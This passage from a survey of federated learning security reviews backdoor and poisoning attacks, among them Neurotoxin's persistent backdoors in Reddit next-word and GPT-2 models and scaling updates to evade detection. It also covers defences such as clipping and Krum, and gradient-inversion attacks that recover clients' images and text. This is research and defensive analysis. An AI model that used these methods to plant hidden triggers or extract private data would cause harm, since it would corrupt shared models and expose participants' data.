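The classification loss covers both ordinary and backdoor examples. The anomaly score measures how suspicious the model would be by the standards of the server's detector, for example through its distance from the shared model. A smaller *α* gives more weight to evading detection. If the server checks only the size of each update and allows lengths up to *S*, the attacker can train without the anomaly score and then scale the update by *S*/‖*x* − *w*ₜ‖, the largest factor that keeps it within the limit.

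Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) pursued the same aim by alternating training steps that serve the attack with steps that keep the update close to an honest participant's. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, that attack changed the label of one randomly picked image, and the attacker had to take part in every round to maintain the backdoor.

Some backdoors need much larger updates than others. With a scaling factor of 80, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" halved it to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. An unusual phrase with a common ending is therefore the easiest to plant. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues capped updates at a length of 15 in rounds of 1,000 clients, the updates for five of their ten phrases exceeded the cap. When they also added some noise,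 the attack still worked if at least 5% of the round's clients were malicious, though much better for some phrases than others.

Krum doesn't average updates, so an attacker doesn't need to scale up its own. The attacker only has to submit a backdoored model close enough to the current one for Krum to select it.

### Splitting the trigger

Colluding clients that all train on the same trigger tend to send similar updates, and a server can look for that similarity. In *DBA*, short for "distributed backdoor attack", Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided the trigger into pieces instead. In the image tests, four clients each added a different piece of a pattern to their pictures, and none trained on the whole pattern. The shared model still responded most strongly to the whole pattern. It classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the image contained any single piece, but classified it as a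 2 when the image contained all four.

On MNIST, 50 rounds after a scaled attack, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for a whole trigger planted by one client. Xie and colleagues also tested FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients that keep sending similar updates. By round 30, the split trigger had reached 91.6% success and the whole trigger 2.9%. FoolsGold reduced the weight of each of the four attackers, but their combined weight could still exceed that of the single attacker who planted the whole trigger. Part of the split trigger's advantage may therefore come from having more attackers, all of which took part in every round of this test.

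MNIST is also relatively easy to attack. According to Nguyen and colleagues, basic aggregation rules are very vulnerable to backdoors on MNIST unless the server has clean validation data. But the pattern also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes. Against a server that used the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates), the whole trigger failed for at least 80 rounds, while the split trigger succeeded.

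### Does clipping stop backdoors?

A server can shorten long updates instead of trying to identify attackers. Norm clipping with a bound *M* replaces each update *u* with

*u* / max(1, ‖*u*‖/*M*)

so anything longer than *M* shrinks to length *M* and keeps its direction. With 30 equal clients and *M* = 3, one attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 per round.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) argued that bounding the length of each client's update is largely enough to stop such attacks. They used EMNIST digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, knew the bound, and took part in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little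 random noise to the clipped updates weakened it further. Even without a defence, the attack became less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

Earlier researchers had assumed that only the attacker held examples of the chosen inputs. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold them too, with correct labels, so those clients' training kept correcting the planted error. They also found that a backdoor covering more writers was harder to plant.

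Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied that an attacker would choose "edge cases", inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. One attack made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another made a digit classifier label 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. Neither kind of picture appears in its classifier's original dataset, so ordinary training does little to correct the error.

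Their proof also helps to explain why such a backdoor can fit under a clipping bound. Suppose that changing each edge-case input by at most *ε* is enough to make the model give the attacker's answer. Then, under certain conditions, the attacker can get the same answer on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights *W* of one layer to *W*′, where

‖*W* − *W*′‖ ≤ *ε* √(number of edge-case inputs) / *ρ*

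Here *ρ* measures how distinct the inputs are at that layer. Fewer inputs allow a smaller change, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding about the number of writers.

In the experiments, one attacker took part in every tenth round. Whenever its model moved more than a set distance from the shared model, the attacker pulled it back within that distance. With a well-chosen distance, the attack got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Plain data poisoning with edge cases also got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum usually stopped it. Adding enough noise could also stop the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy, especially on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

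Wang and colleagues then gave honest clients some of the edge cases with correct labels. This weakened the attack, as Sun and colleagues' argument implies, but the attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the edge cases. The two papers largely agree that clipping works well only when honest clients keep supplying the correct labels. They disagree mostly about which inputs an attacker would choose.

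Later tests of clipping also gave mixed results. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that clipping updates to a bound of 5 and adding noise cut a backdoor's success rate to 16% on EMNIST. On Reddit comments, with a bound of 10 and no noise, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. In *FTA* (2023), clipping weakened older attacks on three image datasets but had less effect on an attack with adaptive triggers, which needed a much smaller update.

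Edge-case errors affect few people, but those people may belong to a small group, such as speakers of a minority dialect. Filtering out unusual updates can harm the same groups. In one test by Wang and colleagues, ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates.

Inspecting the finished model instead is also difficult. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network gives the right answer on every possible input is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases. This worst-case result doesn't rule out practical tests for particular kinds of backdoor.

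### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor once the attacker leaves. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that this particularly hinders a lone attacker, and that model replacement requires more access than many real attackers would have. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early in training, when honest updates were large, soon disappeared, while those planted near convergence tended to last.

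Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, trace the fading to shared parameters. If the backdoor depends on a parameter that honest clients also use, one of their updates will sooner or later push it back. But most of the size of an honest update usually lies in a small share of its parameters. A Neurotoxin attacker therefore does the following:

1. It takes the shared model's last combined update as a forecast of the next one.
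2. It finds the small percentage of parameters that changed most.
3. It trains on its backdoor data, but sets the gradient to zero for those parameters.

For example, if the last update changed four parameters by 0.90, 0.02, −0.40 and 0.01, the attacker might leave the first and third unchanged and store the backdoor in the second and fourth.

The main test used a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with norm clipping and 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The trigger phrases began sentences about nationalities, skin colours or roads in various countries, and the attacker wanted the model to complete them with insults. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Zhang and colleagues ran ten tasks, including one with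 GPT-2, a language model of 120 million parameters, and report that Neurotoxin can make backdoors last twice as long as the best earlier ones. It also made single-word triggers possible, whereas updates from honest clients had almost always overwritten them.

Even these backdoors eventually fade if honest training continues, but the attacker only needs one to last until the server releases a version of the model.

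### Generating the poisoned images

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) return to flipping one class into another in *PoiCGAN*, but try to make the resulting updates less conspicuous. Their attack uses a conditional GAN, which generates images to match a given label. Its discriminator normally learns to accept real images with their true labels and reject generated ones, but the attacker also trains it to accept real source-class images with the target label. The generator therefore learns to produce images that look like the source class when given the target label. Malicious clients then train on these images, which are already mislabelled.

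A GAN trained for too few iterations produces images that lack the source class's features, while too many iterations make the images nearly identical to real ones. The attack then becomes ordinary label flipping, which conflicts more with honest training. In the experiments, 200 iterations gave the best balance.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on steel defects, power-line faults and material textures, with 20 clients, of which eight were malicious:

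| | PoiCGAN | Three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, no defence | 84.0% | 15.6 to 30.8 points lower |
| Average fall in main-task accuracy, no defence | 8.9 points | more than 20.1 points |
| Average success rate under Krum, RLR and FLAME | 67.2% | 16.2%, 21.0% and 29.6% |

RLR adjusts the server's learning rate in response to suspicious updates. The abstract describes the 84% as an improvement over earlier attacks, but the results section reports it as the success rate.

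The malicious models were also much closer to the honest ones than in the earlier attacks, at least after Liu and colleagues reduced every model to two dimensions. But the attackers controlled 40% of the clients, and accuracy fell by nearly nine points, which would probably alert anyone monitoring the model. That fall still looks small given the reported success rate. With six equally common classes, mislabelling 84% of one class would by itself lower accuracy by up to 14 points, unless the model already got many of those images wrong.

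## How serious is poisoning under realistic conditions?

The PoiCGAN attackers controlled eight of 20 clients, and many of the earlier experiments also gave attackers between 10% and 40% of clients. How serious poisoning is depends largely on whether a real attacker could control that large a share, and on what counts as poisoning, which surveys don't entirely agree on.

### What counts as poisoning?

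Surveys generally distinguish attacks that corrupt training data from those that alter model updates, and attacks that cause general damage from those that cause chosen errors, but they group the attacks differently. *SoK* sorts them by what the attacker corrupts and adds a hybrid class for attacks that corrupt both data and updates, such as model replacement. Most data poisoning is targeted, unlike most model poisoning, so *SoK*'s results for "data poisoning" are mainly results for backdoors.

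Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues group poisoning, backdoors, GAN-based attacks and Sybil attacks under "Byzantine attacks". They treat a Sybil attack as a way to amplify poisoning rather than as poisoning in itself. They put free riding, which means taking the shared model without contributing to it, in a separate category and call it exploitative rather than malicious. Yet some free riders send random noise to hide that they aren't contributing, and sending random noise is also the crudest form of untargeted poisoning. In that case the two differ only in motive, because the server receives the same update either way.

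GAN-based attacks are harder to classify as either poisoning or privacy attacks. In the version that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues count as poisoning, a client tries to learn about other clients' data by training a GAN to imitate it, then uses the imitations to produce harmful updates.

Few authors treat poisoning and data leakage together. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that only one of 16 surveys attempts to cover both security and privacy. That count looks too strict, since their comparison table lists several earlier surveys as covering attacks and defences of both kinds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves privacy attacks to future work.

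*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a handbook chapter, covers both subjects but gives each its own threat model. The leakage attacker only reads updates, often at the server, while the poisoning attacker is a malicious client. Most of the poisoning defences the chapter reviews need a trusted server that inspects updates, but such a server is also in the best position to extract private data from those updates. The chapter mentions a client that tampers with training to learn whether others hold a particular record, but lists it under privacy. The main link between the two subjects is noise, which can weaken both kinds of attack, though Wei and colleagues say there has been little effort to design noise that protects against both.

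### How many clients would an attacker need?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) challenged the usual assumptions about attackers. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Google, pointed out that leading attacks assumed an adversary controlling up to 25% of clients, and that some defences allowed for 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

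The table applies several shares to Gboard as a whole, to the 35.5 million phones available for the Japanese-language run described earlier, and to a group of ten hospitals:

| Malicious share | Of 1 billion phones | Of 35.5 million phones | Average in a round of 6,500 phones | Of ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 3,550 | 0.65 | less than one |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 35,500 | 6.5 | less than one |
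| 1% | 10 million | 355,000 | 65 | less than one |
| 20% | 200 million | 7.1 million | 1,300 | two |

An attacker who targets the Gboard model for a single language needs far fewer phones than Gboard's total suggests, but 20% of the phones that train that model is still millions. When ten hospitals train a model together, an attacker who controls just one of them already controls 10% of the clients.

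Random selection is another obstacle for attackers. Many experiments put a fixed number of attackers in every round, but a real server chooses clients at random. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, about half of all 6,500-phone rounds would include no attacker. Chen and colleagues consider a system of 100 clients in which ten take part in each round. An attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round.

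They also calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds, but that figure is for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of them is selected in each of five consecutive rounds, which is enough for attackers who can take turns.

Attackers may also be able to increase their share of the phones available for training. Wei and colleagues note that an attacker can keep its phones permanently on power and wi-fi, so that they always qualify. If honest phones qualify 10% of the time, an attacker with 1% of all phones would then control about 9% of those available. In some of Wei and colleagues' experiments, 10% of clients were malicious, but any given update had a 60% to 90% chance of coming from one of them. To reach even 60% this way, honest phones would have to be available only about 7% of the time.

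Chen and colleagues raise another objection to attacks that need to see the honest updates. The attacker has to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its own update, and the server may have closed the round by then. This applies to the versions of Min-Max and of the attack by Fang and colleagues that did the most damage in earlier tests.

### The case for simple defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that only two kinds of untargeted attacker matter in practice. The first corrupts data in advance without seeing the model. The second controls devices, sees the shared model and alters updates during training. In their tests of realistic conditions, they assumed that the first kind of attacker compromises 0.1% of clients and the second 0.01%, since taking over a device is harder than feeding it bad data.

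They also strengthened the attacks. Their data poisoner flips labels, but adjusts how many so that the update gets past the server's rule. Their model poisoner trains the shared model in reverse, to increase its loss, and then scales the update to avoid detection. Against a plain average, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
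|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but model poisoning by one malicious client in 10,000 lowered the FEMNIST model's accuracy by ten percentage points. An operator would still consider that a serious loss, even if an attacker would need 100,000 phones to reach the same proportion on Gboard.

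The paper's case for simple defences is stronger. When the server used a robust rule, attackers with 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm clipping protected the model as well as far more elaborate rules did. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

Some of the elaborate aggregation rules lowered accuracy even without an attack. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, whereas Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Using Krum on this data would reduce accuracy more than most attacks could.

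For institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective even against a plain average. They considered model poisoning unlikely because banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software. These reasons bear on how likely an attack is, but not much on how much damage it would do. A contract may deter a hospital from cheating, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the hospital's computers. With a plain average and ten equal clients, that intruder would have as much power as the client that sent −5.90 in the earlier example.

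The study also covers only untargeted attacks. A defence that preserves accuracy may still let through a backdoor like those in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, which required control of only 0.01% of clients.

### What a large benchmark found

*SoK* tests that possibility, though with far more attackers. Its researchers ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data and two training algorithms, for 2,040 combinations in all. Every client took part in every round. The results below are averages over the attacks, the two algorithms and both kinds of data:

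| Server's rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

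Norm clipping helped considerably against untargeted attacks but hardly at all against targeted ones. On MNIST, Multi-Krum did slightly worse against untargeted attacks than no defence, but it cut the success of targeted attacks by more than half. Shejwalkar and colleagues' advice to use a simple defence therefore doesn't apply to backdoors, at least when there are this many attackers.

Defences worked less well on non-IID data. Against untargeted attacks, only FLTrust kept average accuracy near 80%, while the next-best defences kept it at about 66%. The researchers conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data.

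The benchmark also showed that some of the more sophisticated attacks were less effective than simple ones. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 71.2% without an attack and 50.3% when attackers sent random noise. Fang and colleagues' attack did about as well as noise, but Min-Max lowered accuracy only to 65.7% and A Little Is Enough only to 70.1%. Among backdoors, an ordinary fixed trigger succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 41% for edge cases and 26% for Neurotoxin.

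These averages need careful interpretation, however. Random noise scores well as an attack partly because several of the 17 defences do little to stop very large updates. A real attacker faces only one defence, so an attack's average over all 17 matters little. The test also can't show how long Neurotoxin's backdoors last after the attackers leave, because every attacker takes part until the end.

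In a separate test on MNIST, 5, 10 or 24 of 50 clients were malicious. As the malicious share rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by about 35 points under Krum but only about one point under FLTrust and divide-and-conquer. Even 10% is a thousand times the 0.01% of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed a model poisoner would control. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a vast population of phones, while the other study's setting is closer to a consortium with several malicious members.

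Mouri and colleagues tested conditions between these extremes. They simulated 10,000 clients, with 1% taking part in each round, and a server that used SignGuard, a rule that filters updates by their signs. Accuracy on the Purchase data fell by 22 percentage points when 5% of clients were malicious and by 73 points when 20% were. A difference of 15 percentage points in the assumed share of malicious clients can therefore determine whether the model is damaged or useless.

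### Faults in the tests

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers had tested 50 published defences. They identified six common faults in the testing and reran experiments to see how much each one matters. Two of the team had also worked on *Back to the Drawing Board*.

| Fault | Frequency in the 50 papers | What a retest showed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | About 30% relied on MNIST | With 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost under 1% accuracy on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
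| Similar data on all clients | About 50% | More uneven data lowered accuracy under attack from 80% to 59% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images |
| Slow training algorithm | About 40% | An attack that had cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% cut it only from 98% to 96% with faster training |
| No large-scale test | 76% | Small shares of attackers did no harm in a system of about 300,000 clients |
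| Weak attacks | About 40% | An attack designed against FLDetector evaded it in most cases |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% | On a lopsided version of CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 48% overall but averaged 27% per class |

These faults bias results in different directions. Easy datasets, similar clients and weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. Slow training exaggerates the threat from attacks because it gives the attacker more rounds to do damage, and small systems exaggerate it by making a 20% share seem attainable.

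Nguyen and colleagues say MNIST is easy because images of the same digit vary little and different digits are easy to tell apart. Khan and colleagues add that honest updates on MNIST lie close together, so malicious ones stand out. On FEMNIST, whose clients differ more, FLDetector missed every malicious client. FLDetector also relies on a history of each client's updates, which a server can't build up when a phone takes part only once or twice.

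The large-scale test used posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 50 clients in each round. Even at this scale, an attack by 20% of clients, or about 60,000, seriously damaged the model. Khan and colleagues report that the attack had no effect on a plain average when attackers made up a small share of clients, but they give the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another. At 2%, a round would include one attacker on average.

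This result is more reassuring than the earlier one, in which 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, but it shows only that this attack failed. If the server takes a plain average of the updates, a single attacker per round could in principle still do great damage. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, and this may have reduced the effect of very large updates.

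*SoK* avoids some of these faults by including strong attacks and non-IID data, but it uses only MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also has every client take part in every round and reports only overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues reran a range of attacks under conditions closer to practice, with random client selection and devices of different speeds. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became ineffective or visibly damaged performance on the main task. Results also varied more across datasets and rounds, so success in the final round alone was a poor measure of an attack.

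### What deployed systems use

Chen and colleagues also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer federated averaging, and 11 list no protection against poisoning. The other three offer Krum, even though it performs worse on non-IID data, and two of them also offer Bulyan. The platform table doesn't list norm clipping as a protection for any of the platforms.

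Computation time may be part of the reason. In *SoK*'s timing tests, most robust statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as a plain average, and divide-and-conquer took 735 times as long. Norm clipping takes little computation, but it requires the norm of each update, which is harder for the server to obtain under secure aggregation.

All the attack results above come from simulations, not deployed systems. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe several poisoning examples as real-world, such as biased data in healthcare applications and tampering with models on household devices, but these are scenarios with no named victim or date. The shares of 0.1% and 0.01% are judgements about what an attacker could manage, not counts of compromised phones.

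## What does an honest user's update reveal?

Anyone who receives an honest client's update can try to infer the client's private data from it. The server is best placed to do this.

### Recovering one example by division

Aono and colleagues' reconstruction of a single example, mentioned earlier, relies on a simple property of fully connected layers. In such a layer, each neuron *i* takes a weighted sum of all the inputs *x*ⱼ and adds a bias:

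*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

Let *δ*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ be the rate at which the loss *L* changes with the neuron's output. A small increase in *W*ᵢⱼ raises *z*ᵢ by *x*ⱼ times as much, while a small increase in *b*ᵢ raises it by exactly as much. The chain rule then gives

∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = *δ*ᵢ *x*ⱼ  and  ∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = *δ*ᵢ

Dividing the first gradient by the second cancels *δ*ᵢ and leaves the input *x*ⱼ. If the client instead sends its parameter change after one training step, the learning rate multiplies both quantities and cancels too.

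Suppose one picture has three pixels, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and its *δ* is −0.4. A second picture has pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, and its *δ* is −0.1.

| | Pixel 1 weight | Pixel 2 weight | Pixel 3 weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from first picture | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.4 |
| Gradient from second picture | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Sum | −0.16 | −0.37 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

With the first picture alone, division returns 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 exactly. With both pictures, it returns 0.32, 0.74 and 0.50, a 4:1 blend of the first and second pictures.

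*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that division still works on a batch if only one example activates a neuron. Many networks use neurons that output zero and pass back no gradient when their weighted sum is negative. If only the first picture activates such a neuron, the neuron's gradient still exposes that picture exactly.

Division recovers the layer's input, which is the original data only if the layer comes first. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, so a later fully connected layer exposes an internal representation of the picture. Sun, Li and colleagues showed in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020) that this representation leaks more when clients hold different kinds of data. Each class has its own row of weights in the last layer, and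 the gradient in that row is much larger if the class occurs in the client's data. A client's pictures therefore stay largely separate in the update if they come from two classes, but blend if they come from ten.

They simulated 100 devices, each with 20 CIFAR-10 pictures from each of two classes, and measured how closely the representations they inferred matched the true ones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

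| Local training | First connected layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass over the data | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 passes | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 10 passes | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 1 pass, IID data | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

### Which words did the client use?

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers by looking up that token's row in an embedding table. The gradient for a row is the sum of the gradients at every position where the token appears in the input. If a token never appears, the gradient for its row is exactly zero.

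If a phone trains on "call the clinic today", the rows for "call", "the" and "clinic" in the model's input embedding table change. The row for "today" does not, because the model predicts the last word but never takes it as input. An observer can therefore list most of the words the phone trained on, regardless of the number of sentences, but not their order.

Some models use the same table to read tokens and to predict them. Prediction assigns some probability to every token in the vocabulary, so every row of the table receives a nonzero gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*. With separate tables, in Pythia-160M, they identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives. With a shared table, in GPT-2, they identified 875 of 906, but only by keeping about 4,100 candidates,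 nearly four in five of which were wrong. Shared tables are standard in smaller models, which are the most likely to be trained on phones.

### Reconstruction by trial and error

When division fails, an attacker can search for data that would have produced the observed gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method, gradient inversion, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). If *x*\* and *y*\* are the client's true input and label, the attacker looks for the *x* and *y* that minimise

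*D*(∇*L*(*x*\*, *y*\*), ∇*L*(*x*, *y*)) + *λω*(*x*)

Here *D* measures the distance between the observed gradient and the one the guess produces, and *ω* penalises implausible guesses. The attacker starts with random noise as the guess. It computes the gradient the current model would produce on the guess, changes the pixels slightly to bring that gradient closer to the observed one, and repeats both steps thousands of times.

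Zhu and colleagues compared gradients by their squared distance, with no penalty, and used a small network. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping and colleagues compared only the gradients' directions and penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures over noise. These changes let them attack larger images and deeper networks.

Most later attacks find the label first. For a single example, the gradient for each class's output is the probability the model assigns to that class, minus one if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative gradient.

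The number of unknowns is one of several things that make inversion harder. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, a standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528, and a batch of 64 such photographs has 9.6 million. Guo and colleagues prove that a bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values per image. The bound is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes an objective with a single minimum, which real networks rarely have.

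Inversion also depends on different pictures producing different gradients. Guo and colleagues found that the gradients of different pictures are more alike in a trained model than in an untrained one, and that reconstructions from it are worse. Pictures of the same class also have similar gradients. In a batch of four, reconstruction quality fell from 22.0 to 14.0 decibels (higher is better) when all four pictures shared a label. In one comparison, architecture mattered more than batch size. A single picture was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 was from the smaller ResNet-18.

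Local training adds a further obstacle. After several steps, the server sees only the total change, and the client computed every gradient but the first at parameters that the server never received. The server can try to simulate the client's training on its guess. Guo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, with batches of 16. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images:

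| Passes over local data | Server simulates training with the right settings | With the wrong settings | Server treats the update as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

They conclude that ordinary federated averaging can resist inversion on its own. Yet with the right settings, reconstructions were no worse after five passes than after one. Most of the protection came from the server not knowing how the client trained, but in a typical system the server sends out the training program.

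### Does it work on realistic image models?

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked five modern image classifiers at full ImageNet resolution and gave the server nearly every advantage: known labels, one local step and one image per update. Only one classifier, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost to noise. Two others leaked faint traces of colour, and the remaining two leaked almost nothing. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained them normally.

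The team first strengthened the attack to check that its weakness did not explain these failures. Many networks rescale their internal values using each batch's mean and variance, and clients share running averages of these statistics. By default, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's own mean. The server has both averages, so it can recover the batch mean as ten times the new average minus nine times the old one. The strengthened attack recovered recognisable content from batches of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures in one version of ResNet-18 but failed on another version of the same size. The second version differed only in rescaling after each convolution instead of before it, so small design choices can determine whether a model leaks.

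These results are limited because Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have learned beforehand what the client's images tend to look like. An earlier attack, GradViT, used such knowledge to reconstruct full-size photographs from vision transformers, which mostly resisted the attacks in this study. The small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging also resemble the ones that leaked. An attack can also appear to fail because its calculations are too imprecise. One detector, in a non-standard training mode, yielded a faint picture only after the researchers increased the numerical precision.

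Apparent successes can mislead too. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that searches among the outputs of a pretrained image generator. It produced convincing pictures of the right class even when they replaced the client's gradient with random noise. Such a picture shows what the class looks like and nothing about the client's own examples, which is the objection Melis and colleagues raised to GAN attacks. (The INFOCOM 2019 attack tries to overcome it by imitating one particular client's data.)

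Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack and consider passive gradient matching the most practical, but they find its results unsatisfactory. Valadi and colleagues call reconstruction improbable for modern image models. Several of Valadi's team work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but the two groups broadly agree.

These judgements can decide whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an inversion attack could expose, and the project ended without an extension. The pilot used tables of patient data, so results from inversion attacks on photographs don't show whether the authority was right.

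### Text and the hidden-dimension limit

Text is harder to reconstruct by small adjustments because words are discrete, with no intermediate values between them. But an attacker can check each word in the vocabulary against the update. DAGER, a 2024 attack by Petrov and colleagues, does this with linear algebra.

Inside a language model, each token becomes a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension. Put the vectors of all *T* tokens in a batch into the rows of a matrix *Z*. For a layer that computes *Q* = *ZW*, the weight gradient is

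∂*L*/∂*W* = *Z*ᵀ (∂*L*/∂*Q*)

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the *T* token vectors, so it lies in the space they span. With *d* = 3 and two tokens, that space is a plane. The vectors of the two real tokens lie in it, and those of other tokens almost never do. With three or more tokens, the span is usually the whole three-dimensional space, so the vector of every word in the vocabulary lies in it and passes the test. DAGER therefore works only while the batch contains fewer tokens than the hidden dimension.

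Noise also defeats DAGER, because it pushes even the right tokens slightly outside the space. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a search that moves each guessed token vector closer to the space across several layers, then picks the nearest word. The attack recovers a sentence one token at a time in models that read from left to right, since a token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, but it has to fit the whole batch at once in models that read in both directions.

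The TIGER attack lets an honest-but-curious server recover text from a single client's gradient, so the server knows whose text it is. In tests on Wikipedia passages with Gemma 3, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, TIGER slightly outperformed the DAGER attack when the gradients had no added noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.001, TIGER still scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap, while DAGER fell almost to zero. The measure ignores word order, so a score of 70% does not mean that 70% of the sentences were correct. On a smaller model that reads in both directions, TIGER scored 60% with batches of up to 16 passages. The attack also requires the server to know how many passages the client used and how long each one was.

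### Does training only an adapter help?

Clients often train only a small addition to a large model. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze each large weight matrix and add the product *BA* of two thin matrices. They train and send only these thin matrices, whose inner dimension *r*, called the rank, is typically between 1 and 64. This lowers DAGER's limit on tokens from the hidden dimension to the rank, which may be too small for even one sentence.

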